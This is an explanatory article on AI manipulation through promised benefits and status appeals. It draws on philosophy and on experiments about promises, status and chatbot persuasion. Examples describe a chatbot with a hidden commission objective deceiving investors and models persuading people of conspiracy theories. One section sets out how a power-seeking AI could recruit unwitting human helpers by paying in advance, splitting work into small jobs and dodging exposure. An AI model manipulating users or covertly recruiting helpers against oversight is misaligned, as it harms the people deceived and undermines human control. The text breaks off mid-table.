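# How AI can manipulate people through promised benefits and competition for status

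## What counts as manipulation by promise or by status

An artificial intelligence (AI) system manipulates people when it changes what they believe or do by bypassing or impairing their reasoning instead of informing it. The most important systems here are chatbots, which run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies. A chatbot can try to influence a person with an argument, but it can also promise a gain or play on how the person ranks against other people. Swindlers and advertisers used both of these latter methods long before computers existed.

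A chatbot can change people's minds without manipulating them, and it can manipulate them by means other than promises or appeals to status. Researchers have a good deal of evidence that chatbots change minds but very little that isolates the effect of a promise or an appeal to status, so the definitions need some care.

### One fund, several ways to sell it

Suppose a user with $10,000 to invest asks a chatbot for advice. Two funds hold the same shares, but one charges 0.2 percent a year and the other 2 percent. The company behind the chatbot earns a commission on the expensive fund and has instructed the chatbot to recommend it. That instruction gives the chatbot a hidden objective, meaning a goal the user does not know about. If the shares grow by 6 percent a year before fees, after twenty years the user would have about $30,900 in the cheap fund or about $21,900 in the expensive one,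 and would get nothing in return for the $9,000 difference.

The chatbot first tells the user, truthfully, that the expensive fund owns shares in 500 large companies, has an experienced manager and has grown in most years of the past decade. When the user hesitates, it promises that anyone who joins this week will double their money within a year. When that fails too, it says that people as clever as the user have already invested.

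Using promised benefits or competition for status to influence people is persuasion in the broad sense. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. (Some philosophers use the word only for reasoned argument, which the paper calls rational persuasion.) It defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction but puts more emphasis on secrecy. It says persuasion can offer reasons that a person consciously evaluates, while manipulation often obscures the influencer's aims.

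Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, and Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. The chatbot deceives any user who believes its promise of doubled money. Its remark about clever buyers may deceive nobody, since clever people may well have bought the fund. The opening facts are true, but they can still mislead if the chatbot deliberately leaves out the cheaper fund. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes a similar case, in which a charity collects for a good cause but doesn't mention how much of the money pays for salaries and other overheads. So the factual pitch counts as rational persuasion only if the chatbot also mentions the fee and the cheaper fund.

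Coercion changes a person's options. A chatbot that controlled the user's bank account and refused to release any money until the user bought the fund would be coercing them. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes Joseph Raz as saying that manipulation instead leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". An honest offer also changes the options, but by adding to them. If the company pays $200 to everyone who moves their savings into the fund, states the conditions and then actually pays, the user can weigh $200 against $9,000 and decline.

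The $200 and the doubled money are both promised benefits. A promised benefit is a gain that someone holds out to a person in return for believing or doing something, whether or not the gain ever arrives. The doubled money is also a false promise, because the promiser cannot ensure it and it is very unlikely to arrive. This definition of a false promise doesn't depend on the promiser's state of mind, so it can be applied to chatbots without settling whether a language model believes what it writes. An adviser who estimates a return of 6 percent, calls it an estimate and gets 3 percent has made a mistake rather than a false promise.

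Status is a person's standing in the eyes of others. Because it depends on rank, it cannot rise for everyone at once. A status appeal is an attempt to influence someone through flattery, rank, rivalry or the fear of falling behind. The line about clever buyers combines flattery with a hint that the user is late. Akbulut and colleagues look for eight manipulative cues in a chatbot's messages: false promises, social conformity pressure, appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning outsiders, false urgency, making people doubt their surroundings, and making them doubt their own perception. Flattery and rivalry are not separate cues, so a count based on this list covers promises better than status.

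### What makes influence manipulative

The remark about clever buyers is hard to classify because the chatbot makes it openly, it may be true, and it threatens nobody. Whether it counts as manipulation depends on the definition, and philosophers have proposed several.

One answer is that manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how a person decides. The chatbot's secret commission fits this description well, but the compliment fits it badly because most adults recognise a salesman's compliment. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects with the example of a car seller who appeals to status by asking a buyer to imagine what colleagues will think when they see the car. If the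 buyer sees through the line, the hidden-influence view implies that no manipulation took place, so whether the seller manipulated depends on how alert the buyer was. A defender can reply that anyone who sees the pressure and gives way has simply acted on a bad reason. That reply seems too quick, because guilt trips and peer pressure work openly and most people would still call them manipulative.

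Noggle describes belief, desire and emotion as three levers that a manipulator operates, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that bear on the decision. Their strongest desire should be for whatever they think they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move a lever away from the setting they consider ideal for the other person. The promise of doubled money works on belief. The compliment works on pride, so that the person thinks more about who else has bought the fund than about the fee. People can know that someone is tempting them and still give in.

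Noggle's account is difficult to apply to AI because it depends on what the manipulator considers right for the other person to feel. Gillian Brock raised the case of an advertiser who sincerely believes the advertisement, and Noggle accepted that this person does not manipulate anyone, even if the method has little to do with reasoning. This is harder to accept with a chatbot. If a language model has no view about what the user ought to feel, it cannot intend to lead the user astray, and on this account only somebody at the company behind it could be a manipulator.

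On Klenk's own definition, a person acts manipulatively by aiming to get someone to do, think or feel something through some method, while disregarding whether the method reveals whatever reasons there are for it. The car seller picks the line about colleagues because it sells cars. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, renamed this carelessness "indifference", since schemers tend to take great care over their schemes, and extended the idea to systems without intentions by asking what explains the choice of method. YouTube's recommender picks the next video because it is likely to hold the viewer's attention, not to show the viewer a reason to watch. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) applies the same test to future AI that optimises for effective influence on its users, and a fund chatbot that its developers had tuned on sales figures would count as manipulative under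 it.

Klenk's test might count too much as manipulation. If true and complete facts about the two funds happened to bring in the most money, the chatbot would recite them for that reason alone, and on Klenk's test it would be manipulating a user it had fully informed. Klenk leans towards the same verdict on a politician who argues well only because good arguments win votes, and lists the danger of classing too much generative AI as manipulative among the problems still to solve.

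The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several other ways of handling machines: drop the requirement of intent, say that what machines do is only "manipulation-like", or blame designers who took too little care. Philosophers also still disagree about how to define manipulation in general, and the Journal of Practical Ethics has devoted a special issue to a debate between Noggle and Shlomo Cohen. Cohen doubts that any strict definition exists and treats manipulation as a cluster concept, with cases that resemble the clear examples to varying degrees.

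For research on chatbots, the effect on the user's reasoning is probably the best criterion for manipulation. Researchers can apply it without a theory of machine intention, and a chatbot's behavior can still count as manipulation when the user notices it. Akbulut and colleagues include "deliberately" in their definition, but they measure manipulation by counting cues in the text, which can be present whether or not anyone intended them.

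### When an incentive manipulates

An incentive gives a person a reason to act, so a true and open one usually manipulates nobody. A user who accepts a real $200 bonus is responding to something that exists. Joel Feinberg, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, put enticement near the gentle end of a scale that runs from simple requests to outright compulsion. But the way a true offer is presented can still manipulate people. For example, a chatbot that mentions the $200 in every message and the fee only once gives the bonus far more attention than it deserves.

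A false promise counts as manipulation on nearly any account. The user does not know that the money will never come, the belief is false, and the promise reveals no reason to buy because there isn't one. The only exception is Noggle's allowance for sincerity, which would excuse a promise made by someone who believes it, though the user could still lose their savings.

A true promise is harder to classify when it is timed to the user's need. Suppose the chatbot waits to mention the bonus until the user says they have lost their job and fallen behind on the rent. Everything it says is true, and the company will pay. In Noggle's closest example, from the Bible, Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. Both reminders are true, but Noggle still counts this as manipulation because Satan is trying to make a desire override Christ's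 own judgement about what to do.

The text of an offer may not show whether it manipulates, so anyone who wants to find out also has to know how the system chose when to make it. A lender who offers an emergency loan to somebody in an emergency has picked the moment when the loan is most useful. A seller could make an offer that reads the same but pick the moment when the customer thinks least clearly. *Online Manipulation* (2019) cites journalists' findings that Facebook allowed advertisers to target teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". An advertisement that arrives at such a moment can be entirely accurate, and the teenager has no way of knowing why it came then.

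True information about rank raises a similar difficulty. The chatbot might correctly tell the user that 70 percent of customers of the same age have larger savings, then recommend the expensive fund as a way to catch up. If people with the same income have saved more, the user may be paying too much in fees, and a good adviser would say so. But the comparison doesn't show that this fund would help, and in this case it would make the problem worse. Noggle describes a man who, during an argument about whose family to visit for the holidays, reminds his partner that her employer may lay people off. The risk is real but irrelevant to the holidays, and he mentions it because an anxious partner is easier to bully. A salesman can use rivalry in the same way, to make a customer easier to persuade.

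These cases depend on whether the fact is relevant to the choice. Someone who has entered an investing contest is trying to rank highly, so a chatbot that reports their rank is being helpful. Noggle concedes that there is no procedure for determining what is relevant to a given decision. So although researchers can check a promise of doubled money against the fund's record, they have to judge whether a true remark about rank is manipulative, and reasonable people will differ on that.

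### Harm, and how researchers measure influence

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm comes from the attempt itself, which fails to respect the person's ability to deliberate, and they hold that every act of manipulation involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the influence changes what the person believes or does and the change goes against the person's interests. A user who laughs at the promise of doubled money suffers only process harm, while one who buys the fund also loses the $9,000. The European Union's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes.

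A chatbot might also flatter someone into choosing the cheap fund, which would be a process harm with a good outcome. An honest adviser might argue in good faith for the expensive fund, and the client would lose as much money as if they had been manipulated. Counting manipulative cues is therefore a poor way to estimate how many people ended up worse off. Not everyone accepts that the process is always harmful. Cohen considers it manipulation to soothe someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes well, and denies that manipulation is even typically bad.

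Researchers need a comparison to find out whether a chatbot has any effect. Suppose they recruit 200 people and randomly assign 100 to talk to the chatbot that promises to double their money and 100 to read a plain fact sheet about the fund. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in wealth, caution and gullibility, so a later difference between them comes from either the chatbot or luck. The group that reads the fact sheet is the control condition, which means it does not get the influence being tested.

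Suppose 40 of 100 people buy the fund after talking to the chatbot, and 25 of 100 buy it after reading the fact sheet. The odds of buying are 40 to 60 (0.67) in the first group and 25 to 75 (0.33) in the second, which gives an odds ratio of 2. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The chatbot group had only 1.6 times as many buyers, so readers who mistake odds ratios for ratios of probabilities will overestimate effects when the outcome is fairly common.

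Even a large odds ratio in this experiment would not show that the promise led people to buy the fund. The chatbot group also had a whole conversation, which might have persuaded them without the promise. To measure the promise's effect, the researchers would have to add a group that talks to the same chatbot about the same fund but hears only facts. An experiment on the remark about clever buyers would need the same control.

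It also matters whether researchers measure changes in belief or in behaviour. Belief is what people say they think, usually rated on a numerical scale before and after. Behaviour is what they do, such as signing a petition or handing over money. People can rate a fund highly and never buy it, or buy it despite private doubts because their friends have. According to Akbulut and colleagues, even the earlier experiments that measured AI's influence on people measured only belief, so their own study also had participants decide whether to give up part of a bonus.

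## Why promised gains and comparison with others move people

Psychologists have found that people commonly use money and comparison to get their way with partners, friends and parents. *Tactics of Manipulation* (Buss, Gomes and colleagues, 1987) listed six tactics: charm, silent treatment, coercion, reason, regression (sulking and whining) and debasement (acting humble or pitiful). David Buss's follow-up, *Manipulation in close relationships* (1992), found the same six and six more, including monetary reward and social comparison. Both lists include reasoning with someone, so "manipulation" here is closer to persuasion in general. The lists cover only which tactics people use, not how well they work.

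A promise changes what a person expects to get. A comparison changes how they feel about what they already have.

### The arithmetic of a promise

Suppose a stranger asks for a £100 deposit and promises a £300 payout next month. In the simplest account of this choice, a person pays if the size of the payout, multiplied by how likely they think it is, exceeds the deposit. Someone who believes the chance is 50 percent values the payout at £150, so they pay, expecting to gain £50. If the true chance is 5 percent, the payout is worth £15 and their expected loss is £85.

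The offer breaks even if it has a one in three chance of being genuine, so the stranger doesn't have to seem very trustworthy. A person who puts that chance at 40 percent thinks the offer is probably a fraud, but still has an expected gain of £20.

A swindler who will never pay can raise the promised payout at no cost. A sceptic who correctly puts the chance of being paid at 5 percent should refuse an offer of £300, which is worth £15 to them, but an offer of £2,500 is worth £125, enough to justify the deposit. The sensible defence is to trust bigger promises less. If the sceptic lowers the chance to 3 percent on hearing the new figure, the offer is worth £75 and they keep their money. Bigger promises therefore help a swindler only while belief falls more slowly than the payout grows.

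Hiding part of the cost can work even on careful people. Suppose the stranger plans to demand an £80 "release fee" before paying out. Someone who believed they had a 50 percent chance of receiving the payout and knew the full cost was £180 would refuse, because the payout is worth only £150 to them. But if they learn of the fee after handing over the deposit, the £100 is gone whether or not they pay the fee, so they compare £80 with a payout they value at £150. Given what they believe, they are right to pay again. At the true odds, the two payments together lose them £165 on average.

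A deadline takes away the chance to check an offer. Suppose someone is asked for a £100 deposit on an offer that would make them a £200 profit if it's real, and they think it's equally likely to be real or fake. If they pay without checking, they expect to gain £50 on average. If they could first spend an hour on research that would show for certain whether the offer is real, they would expect to gain £100, because half the time they would make the £200 profit and otherwise they would keep their deposit. The hour of research is therefore worth £50 to them, and they lose that £50 when a stranger demands an answer in ten minutes.

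Few people do these sums, and they shouldn't always act on the result. Someone who needs the £100 for rent should want much better odds than one in three. People can also get every number right and still pay because they can't stop thinking about the £300, the sort of temptation Noggle describes. An honest offer works through the same sum as a dishonest one, but with true figures. Still, the account gives an investigator four things to check: the chance, the payout, the cost and the time to decide.

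### Why people believe promises at all

Promises between people are fairly good evidence that they will be kept, even when nobody can enforce them, so giving a stranger's promise a 50 percent chance is less odd than it may seem.

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) tested this with anonymously paired students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Player A could end the game at once, leaving both players with $5, or trust player B. If trusted, B could keep $14 and leave A with nothing, as a purely selfish player would, or give up $4 and roll a die, which paid A $12 unless it came up one. A roll was therefore worth $10 to A on average, so trusting B made sense if A thought B at least 50 percent likely to roll.

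In some sessions, B could first send A a non-binding written note. Notes raised the share of A players who trusted B from 56 to 74 percent, and the share of B players who rolled from 44 to 67 percent. Charness and Dufwenberg then paid each player $7 if A ended the game, so to justify trusting B, A needed to be 70 percent confident that B would roll. In this version, notes raised trust from 23 to 47 percent and rolling from 25 to 49 percent. When A wrote the note instead, neither player's choices clearly changed, so talk alone was not enough to increase trust or rolling.

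The content of the notes mattered a good deal. Across both versions, 79 percent of A's who received a promise trusted B, compared with 37 percent of those who did not. Among B's, 79 percent of those who promised rolled the die, compared with 33 percent of the rest. Some of that gap probably comes from selection, because the students chose whether to promise and honest people may do so more readily. An A who got no promise also knew that B could have made one, which is itself a reason for suspicion. But A's who believed a promise could expect about $7.90 on average, more than they would have got by ending the game in either version.

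The researchers also paid players for accurate guesses about each other, which allows a rough check on the arithmetic of promises. In the $5 version without notes, A's who trusted guessed that 51 percent of B's would roll, and A's who ended the game guessed 28 percent, which is close to what the arithmetic predicts. In the $7 version without notes, the few A's who trusted guessed only 36 percent, about half the confidence they needed, so some people evidently trust for reasons other than expected winnings.

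Charness and Dufwenberg think the B's keep their word, even though breaking it would earn them another $4, because people feel guilty when they disappoint someone's expectations and a promise raises those expectations. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, ran an experiment to separate this from a simpler explanation and concluded that people value keeping a promise for its own sake. Fear of the experimenters' disapproval doesn't seem to be the reason. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment under double-blind conditions, meant to rule out the influence of an onlooker, and the results were statistically indistinguishable.

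The wording of a promise matters too. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg let one player send only a bare promise or nothing, and people behaved much as they did with no messages. Promises worked when people had written them in their own words. This may be relevant to chatbots, which can write a warm and specific note to anyone.

Guilt and attachment to their word discourage people from breaking promises. Someone who gives the same trust to a promise made by a chatbot, or by a swindler using a chatbot to phrase it, is relying on a restraint that may be absent. No participant in these experiments dealt with a machine, so the results don't show how far people extend that trust to such promises.

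### Rank and the wish to be ahead

In his classic paper *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954), the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities. Often they can do this only by comparing themselves with other people. Noba's *Social Comparison*, a chapter from an online psychology textbook, explains that for abilities Festinger added "a unidirectional drive upward", a wish to keep improving. It also notes that people prefer to compare themselves with others like them. For example, a professional athlete mostly compares themselves with other professionals, not amateurs.

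A manipulator can choose whom a person is compared with. A designer who earns £40,000 may earn much more than her old classmates but much less than the ten designers a chatbot picks out for her. Both comparisons can be accurate, and she may never ask why the chatbot chose those ten designers.

Festinger's theory explains why people compare themselves with others, but not how much they care about the result. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reviewed research from several fields in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* and concluded that people care a great deal. They define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person who seems to have something useful to offer. They distinguish it from power, which makes people defer because they have to, and from belonging, which means being liked. In the studies they reviewed, people's well-being,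 self-esteem and health appeared to depend on their status. People watched for changes in their status and reacted strongly to threats to it, and this held across cultures, ages and personalities.

Several well-known lists of basic human motives omit status, and wealth and power predict happiness only weakly. Anderson and colleagues reply that wealth and power are the wrong things to measure. Money earns a person respect only from people who have less of it, so a rich woman among equally rich neighbours gains no standing from her income. This seems right, but it means the review supports only a desire for respect, which a promise of wealth alone may not appeal to.

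The desire for respect can set people against each other because not everyone can have as much as they want. *Striving for superiority* reports a laboratory experiment in which 226 participants felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone did.

Economists call a good positional when its value depends on how it compares with what other people have. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested whether income is positional by asking people to choose between two worlds with identical prices. In the first, they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. The first world was chosen by 33 percent of respondents, who gave up half their income to be ahead. When all the incomes were four times as high, 48 percent did. Neither share is a majority, but both are large for such an expensive choice.

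Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, tried to measure separately how much people care about being richer than others and about being seen as richer. They gave 4,934 Americans choices between imaginary situations that differed in the person's own income, the average income in the country, and what others believed the person earned. On average, the answers implied that people would give up 0.164 percent of their income to make the average income 1 percent lower, and 0.259 percent to have others think them 1 percent richer. For someone earning $50,000, that is $82 and about $130. When the researchers fitted a model to separate the two motives, privately knowing that one is richer was at most 19.3 percent as important as having others believe it. If the same holds for status appeals, a rank that only the user can see should motivate the user less than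 one that friends can also see.

These figures depend heavily on how the researchers asked. They come from participants who earned a bonus for guessing what most others would choose, a method meant to get around people's reluctance to seem vain. Participants who answered for themselves preferred, on average, that others think them poorer. Bottan and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't answer truthfully when asked directly. But they also cite earlier research in which most people thought others cared more about status than they themselves did. If people overestimate others' vanity, the guesses would be too high. Some participants also went against the average and would have paid to raise other people's incomes, perhaps because richer neighbours can support better public services. When the choice was about school grades, people on average wanted their peers to do better.

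*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* rejects the idea that people would sacrifice real income for rank. It argues that the survey answers depend on how the survey is structured and how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income. The reversal in Bottan and colleagues' results supports the point about surveys. The evidence from actual choices is more mixed. Bottan and colleagues cite field studies in which people tended to move to areas with lower average incomes and paid extra for credit cards that would impress acquaintances. Many people probably do care about rank, but exact estimates of what they would pay for it deserve little weight.

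### When everyone competes and everyone pays

Competition can make people act against their shared interest even if nobody cares about rank for its own sake. Suppose two freelancers share £100 of work from the same clients. If they are equally equipped, each gets £50. An AI tool costs £8, and if only one of them buys it, the clients split the work 60 to 40 in the buyer's favour. The first freelancer's income after paying for any tool is then:

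| | The other does not buy | The other buys |
|---|---|---|
| **Buys the tool** | £52 | £42 |
| **Does not buy** | £50 | £40 |

Each freelancer is £2 better off buying the tool, whatever the other does, so both buy it. They are then equally equipped again and split the work evenly, but each ends with £42 instead of £50, and the seller of the tool has the other £16.

The seller told no lies. An advertisement that reads "your competitors can buy this too" would be accurate and relevant, so it would not be manipulative under most of the definitions in the previous section. The freelancers reasoned correctly and still lost out. Better information wouldn't help them. An agreement not to buy would help if each could trust the others to keep it, which might be possible between two people but not among two million.

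The price can rise to just under £10 before buying stops being worthwhile. That limit depends only on how much work the tool moves from one freelancer to the other. If the tool also made them more productive, so that together they could earn £120, each would end with £52 and both would be glad to have it. So a rush to buy doesn't prove that the buyers are in a trap. If the clients didn't care about the tool at all, talk of falling behind would be false, but a seller could still use that fear to get each freelancer to waste £8 on a tool that doesn't work.

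The best evidence that people get caught like this comes from social media. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much money each student would need to give up an app for four weeks while everyone else kept it. Users wanted $55 on average for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students they might later receive a real offer, with terms that depended on their answers.

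They next asked how much money students would want to leave if the other participants at their university had also been offered money to leave. The averages fell to $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram, as one would expect, because an app is less useful with fewer friends on it. Finally, they asked about switching off all participating students' accounts at once, including the student's own. Users would pay an average of $24 for this to happen on TikTok and $6 on Instagram. Some 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users put a negative value on having the app around.

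Bursztyn and colleagues treat the gap between the first answer and the last as the cost of being left out. On average, a TikTok user loses $55 in value by quitting alone but would pay $24 for everybody to quit, so being the only one without the app costs $79. The figure for Instagram is $53. They compare the situation to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two people whose best individual choices leave both worse off, and the freelancers face the same dilemma.

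In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn and colleagues report why people stay on apps they wish they could switch off for everyone. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 40 percent of these TikTok users and 76 percent of these Instagram users. Students who didn't use the apps were willing to pay even more than users to be rid of them. The researchers found no such pattern for map apps, which they included for comparison, and only 5 percent of respondents would prefer a world without them. A general dislike of technology or a quirk in the questions is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

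When the researchers asked directly, only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, though 60 percent had put a negative value on it in the experiment. Perhaps some people would like everyone to take a month's break from the app but wouldn't want it gone for good. For Instagram, the direct question gave a higher figure than the experiment, 57 percent. The sample consisted entirely of students. Fear of missing out is also only partly about status, since it includes missing news and invitations. The experiments show that people will use something because others do, even while wishing that nobody did, but not that a person or a machine persuaded them to use it.

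Bursztyn and colleagues point out that if people buy a product partly to avoid being left out, a company can profit by making it worse to be left out. Their example is the iPhone's green message bubbles, which make it obvious to iPhone users when they are texting someone with another brand of phone. The colour marks out people who don't have an iPhone without making the iPhone any better.

### What AI could add

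Swindlers and advertisers already use promises and rivalry, so a machine that copied them would change little unless it worked more cheaply or more skilfully. Cost is the plainest difference. Suppose one person in a hundred falls for the £100 deposit, and a swindler spends £5 worth of time on each conversation. A thousand conversations bring in £1,000 and cost £5,000, so the fraud isn't worthwhile. If an equally persuasive chatbot can hold each conversation for 5 pence, the same thousand cost £50 and leave a profit of £950.

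A chatbot can also keep up a friendly conversation for months and make its offer in the week when the person needs money. It can tailor the offer to what the person wants and whom they envy, which people reveal in conversation. One user might respond to a promise of early retirement, while another might care more about how their salary compares with a younger brother's. Developers can have the system learn from replies which phrasing gets people to pay, even if nobody understands why it works. A system that also controls rewards can learn when to give them.

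The same chatbot may advise two rival freelancers and could truthfully tell each that the other is thinking of buying, which a single human salesman can rarely do.

All of these are advantages in principle, and an honest adviser would have them too. A patient chatbot that has information about its user could go through the deposit offer with them and point out the missing release fee. Experiments are needed to show whether AI influences people more than a human or a leaflet does.

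### Could an AI buy human help?

Some writers on AI risk take this argument much further. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation among the abilities that a machine much smarter than people could use to recruit human support. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has argued that AIs trying to seize power could find human allies, in part by promising to treat them well afterwards. An AI has no hands and may lack passwords, money or legal standing, all of which people could supply. It could offer people wealth, or warn them that a rival will accept the offer if they refuse.

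People often reply that such an AI could not make its promises believable. A company can be sued if it doesn't pay what it owes, but an AI that is breaking the law to gain power cannot sign an enforceable contract, and nothing would force it to keep its promises once it had won. Revolutionaries have often turned on their allies for much the same reason. People who want an AI's cooperation may even be better able to make deals than the AI, since they can bind themselves through legal institutions.

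The reply concerns the chance of payment in the earlier arithmetic. Suppose helping would cost a person the equivalent of £50,000, counting the risk of prison, and the AI offers £1 million. The offer is worth taking if the person puts the chance of payment above 5 percent. A well-informed person who thinks about what happens after the AI wins may well put it lower, in which case the offer is not worth taking and the reply succeeds.

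An AI that can't offer an enforceable contract can still move people who believe its promise, because they act on the chance of a reward as they perceive it. The stranger who wanted a £100 deposit had no enforceable contract to offer either, and fraud is profitable because enough people pay without one. Students in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment trusted anonymous promises that nobody could enforce, although they were dealing with fellow students and had only a few dollars at stake. An AI could also avoid the problem by paying in advance, or by splitting the work into small jobs and paying for each on delivery. The people doing these jobs might not know that they were working for an AI, or what the work was for.

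Looking for people who will believe the offer risks exposure, however. Suppose one person in a thousand would accept such an offer and one in a hundred would report it. An AI that approached 10,000 people would gain about ten helpers and prompt about a hundred reports. A swindler can keep operating after that many complaints, but an AI that needs to stay hidden may not be able to. It would have to choose its targets well, and the people with the most useful access, such as engineers at AI companies, may be harder than most to fool. So the reply probably does rule out a large alliance of people who know what they are joining, but it is a much weaker reason to rule out a handful of deceived helpers.

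It doesn't help against rivalry either. Suppose two competing companies are considering whether to give an AI system more access to their computers with less supervision. If only one does so, it takes business from the other. If both do, neither gains an advantage and both take on the risk. Their managers face the same choice as the freelancers, and they don't need to believe any promise about the future, because the system's work is useful immediately. They may understand the danger and still go ahead, unless a law or an agreement restrains both companies.

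## Experiments on persuasion by conversation

In most experiments on AI persuasion, the chatbot discusses politics and offers participants nothing for agreeing with it. These experiments show how much conversation alone can change people's views, so they provide a baseline for testing whether promises or appeals to status make a chatbot more persuasive.

In the usual design, participants rate how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talk to a chatbot that the researchers have told to argue for the statement, and rate their agreement again. A control group either has no conversation or chats about something harmless. The effect is the gap between the two groups' average final ratings, in points. An effect of 10 points doesn't necessarily mean that 10 percent of people changed sides, because it could mean that everyone agreed slightly more, or that one person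 in ten went from complete opposition to complete support while nobody else moved.

### How far opinions move

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies. More than 42,000 British adults discussed 707 political positions with 19 language models. (Early accounts gave 76,977 participants because they counted people again each time they took part.) Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. In the average condition, the conversation moved participants 9.4 points towards the model's position, and those who had disagreed with it at the start moved 15.2 points.

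Reading a short message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had some people read a 200-word message by GPT-4o, which moved them 6.1 points. People who talked to the same model moved 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved readers 6.9 points, and those who talked to the model moved 3.6 points more. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

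Larger models were more persuasive, but how developers trained them mattered more. Using ten times as much computing power in the initial training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would change a person's opinion most, and sent only that reply. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o.

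Chatbots shifted American voters much less than Canadian or Polish ones. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), puts the effect at 2 to 3 points, about a third of which remained a month later. The health news site The Doctor Will See You Now reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by 1.5. Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections produced shifts of about ten points. Americans had presumably made up their minds about two very familiar candidates, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Canadians and Poles knew their politicians too.

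Even the American figure is large by the standards of campaigning. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, although a shift in votes is not quite the same as a shift in a rating out of 100. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told Scientific American that the results go against the prevailing view that people's political opinions are extremely hard to change.

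### Talking people into conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot can persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. A fact-checking system classed 91 percent of the theories as false.

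In the first of four experiments, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. Belief in the theory started at about 55 out of 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, had similar effects among 814 people, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. In the first experiment, however, large shifts towards the truth were more common than large shifts away from it. When the model argued against the theory, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points away from it, but only 7 percent moved that far towards it when the model argued in favour.

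Newer models had larger effects. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. (Costello and colleagues also found that a correction straight afterwards reversed the effect, and that telling a model to use only accurate claims weakened it.)

The researchers allowed the models to lie in most of these experiments, so this was manipulation by nearly any definition, but it worked without promises or appeals to status. People didn't seem to resent it. In the first experiment, they rated the model that argued for the conspiracy as less adversarial and its arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose slightly more than the other group's. This may be partly because the model told them that a theory they half believed was right.

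The participants were all undecided, so the results don't show how a chatbot would affect firm sceptics. The experiments also had no control group without a persuasive conversation. Costello and colleagues rely instead on earlier work in which people who chatted about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs. This is reasonable, but it leaves the comparison between models more reliable than any single figure for belief change.

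### AI against people who are paid to persuade

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive than a person. In the study, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question, and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone. Others chatted during the quiz with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, who tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

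Quiz takers gave the answer that Claude wanted 67.5 percent of the time, against 59.9 percent for human persuaders. Most of that lead came from the wrong answers, where Claude got its way 45.7 percent of the time and people 35.4 percent. These figures overstate the persuaders' influence, because people who took the quiz alone already got about 30 percent of the questions wrong. Accuracy is a better guide:

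| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Quiz alone | 70.2% |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
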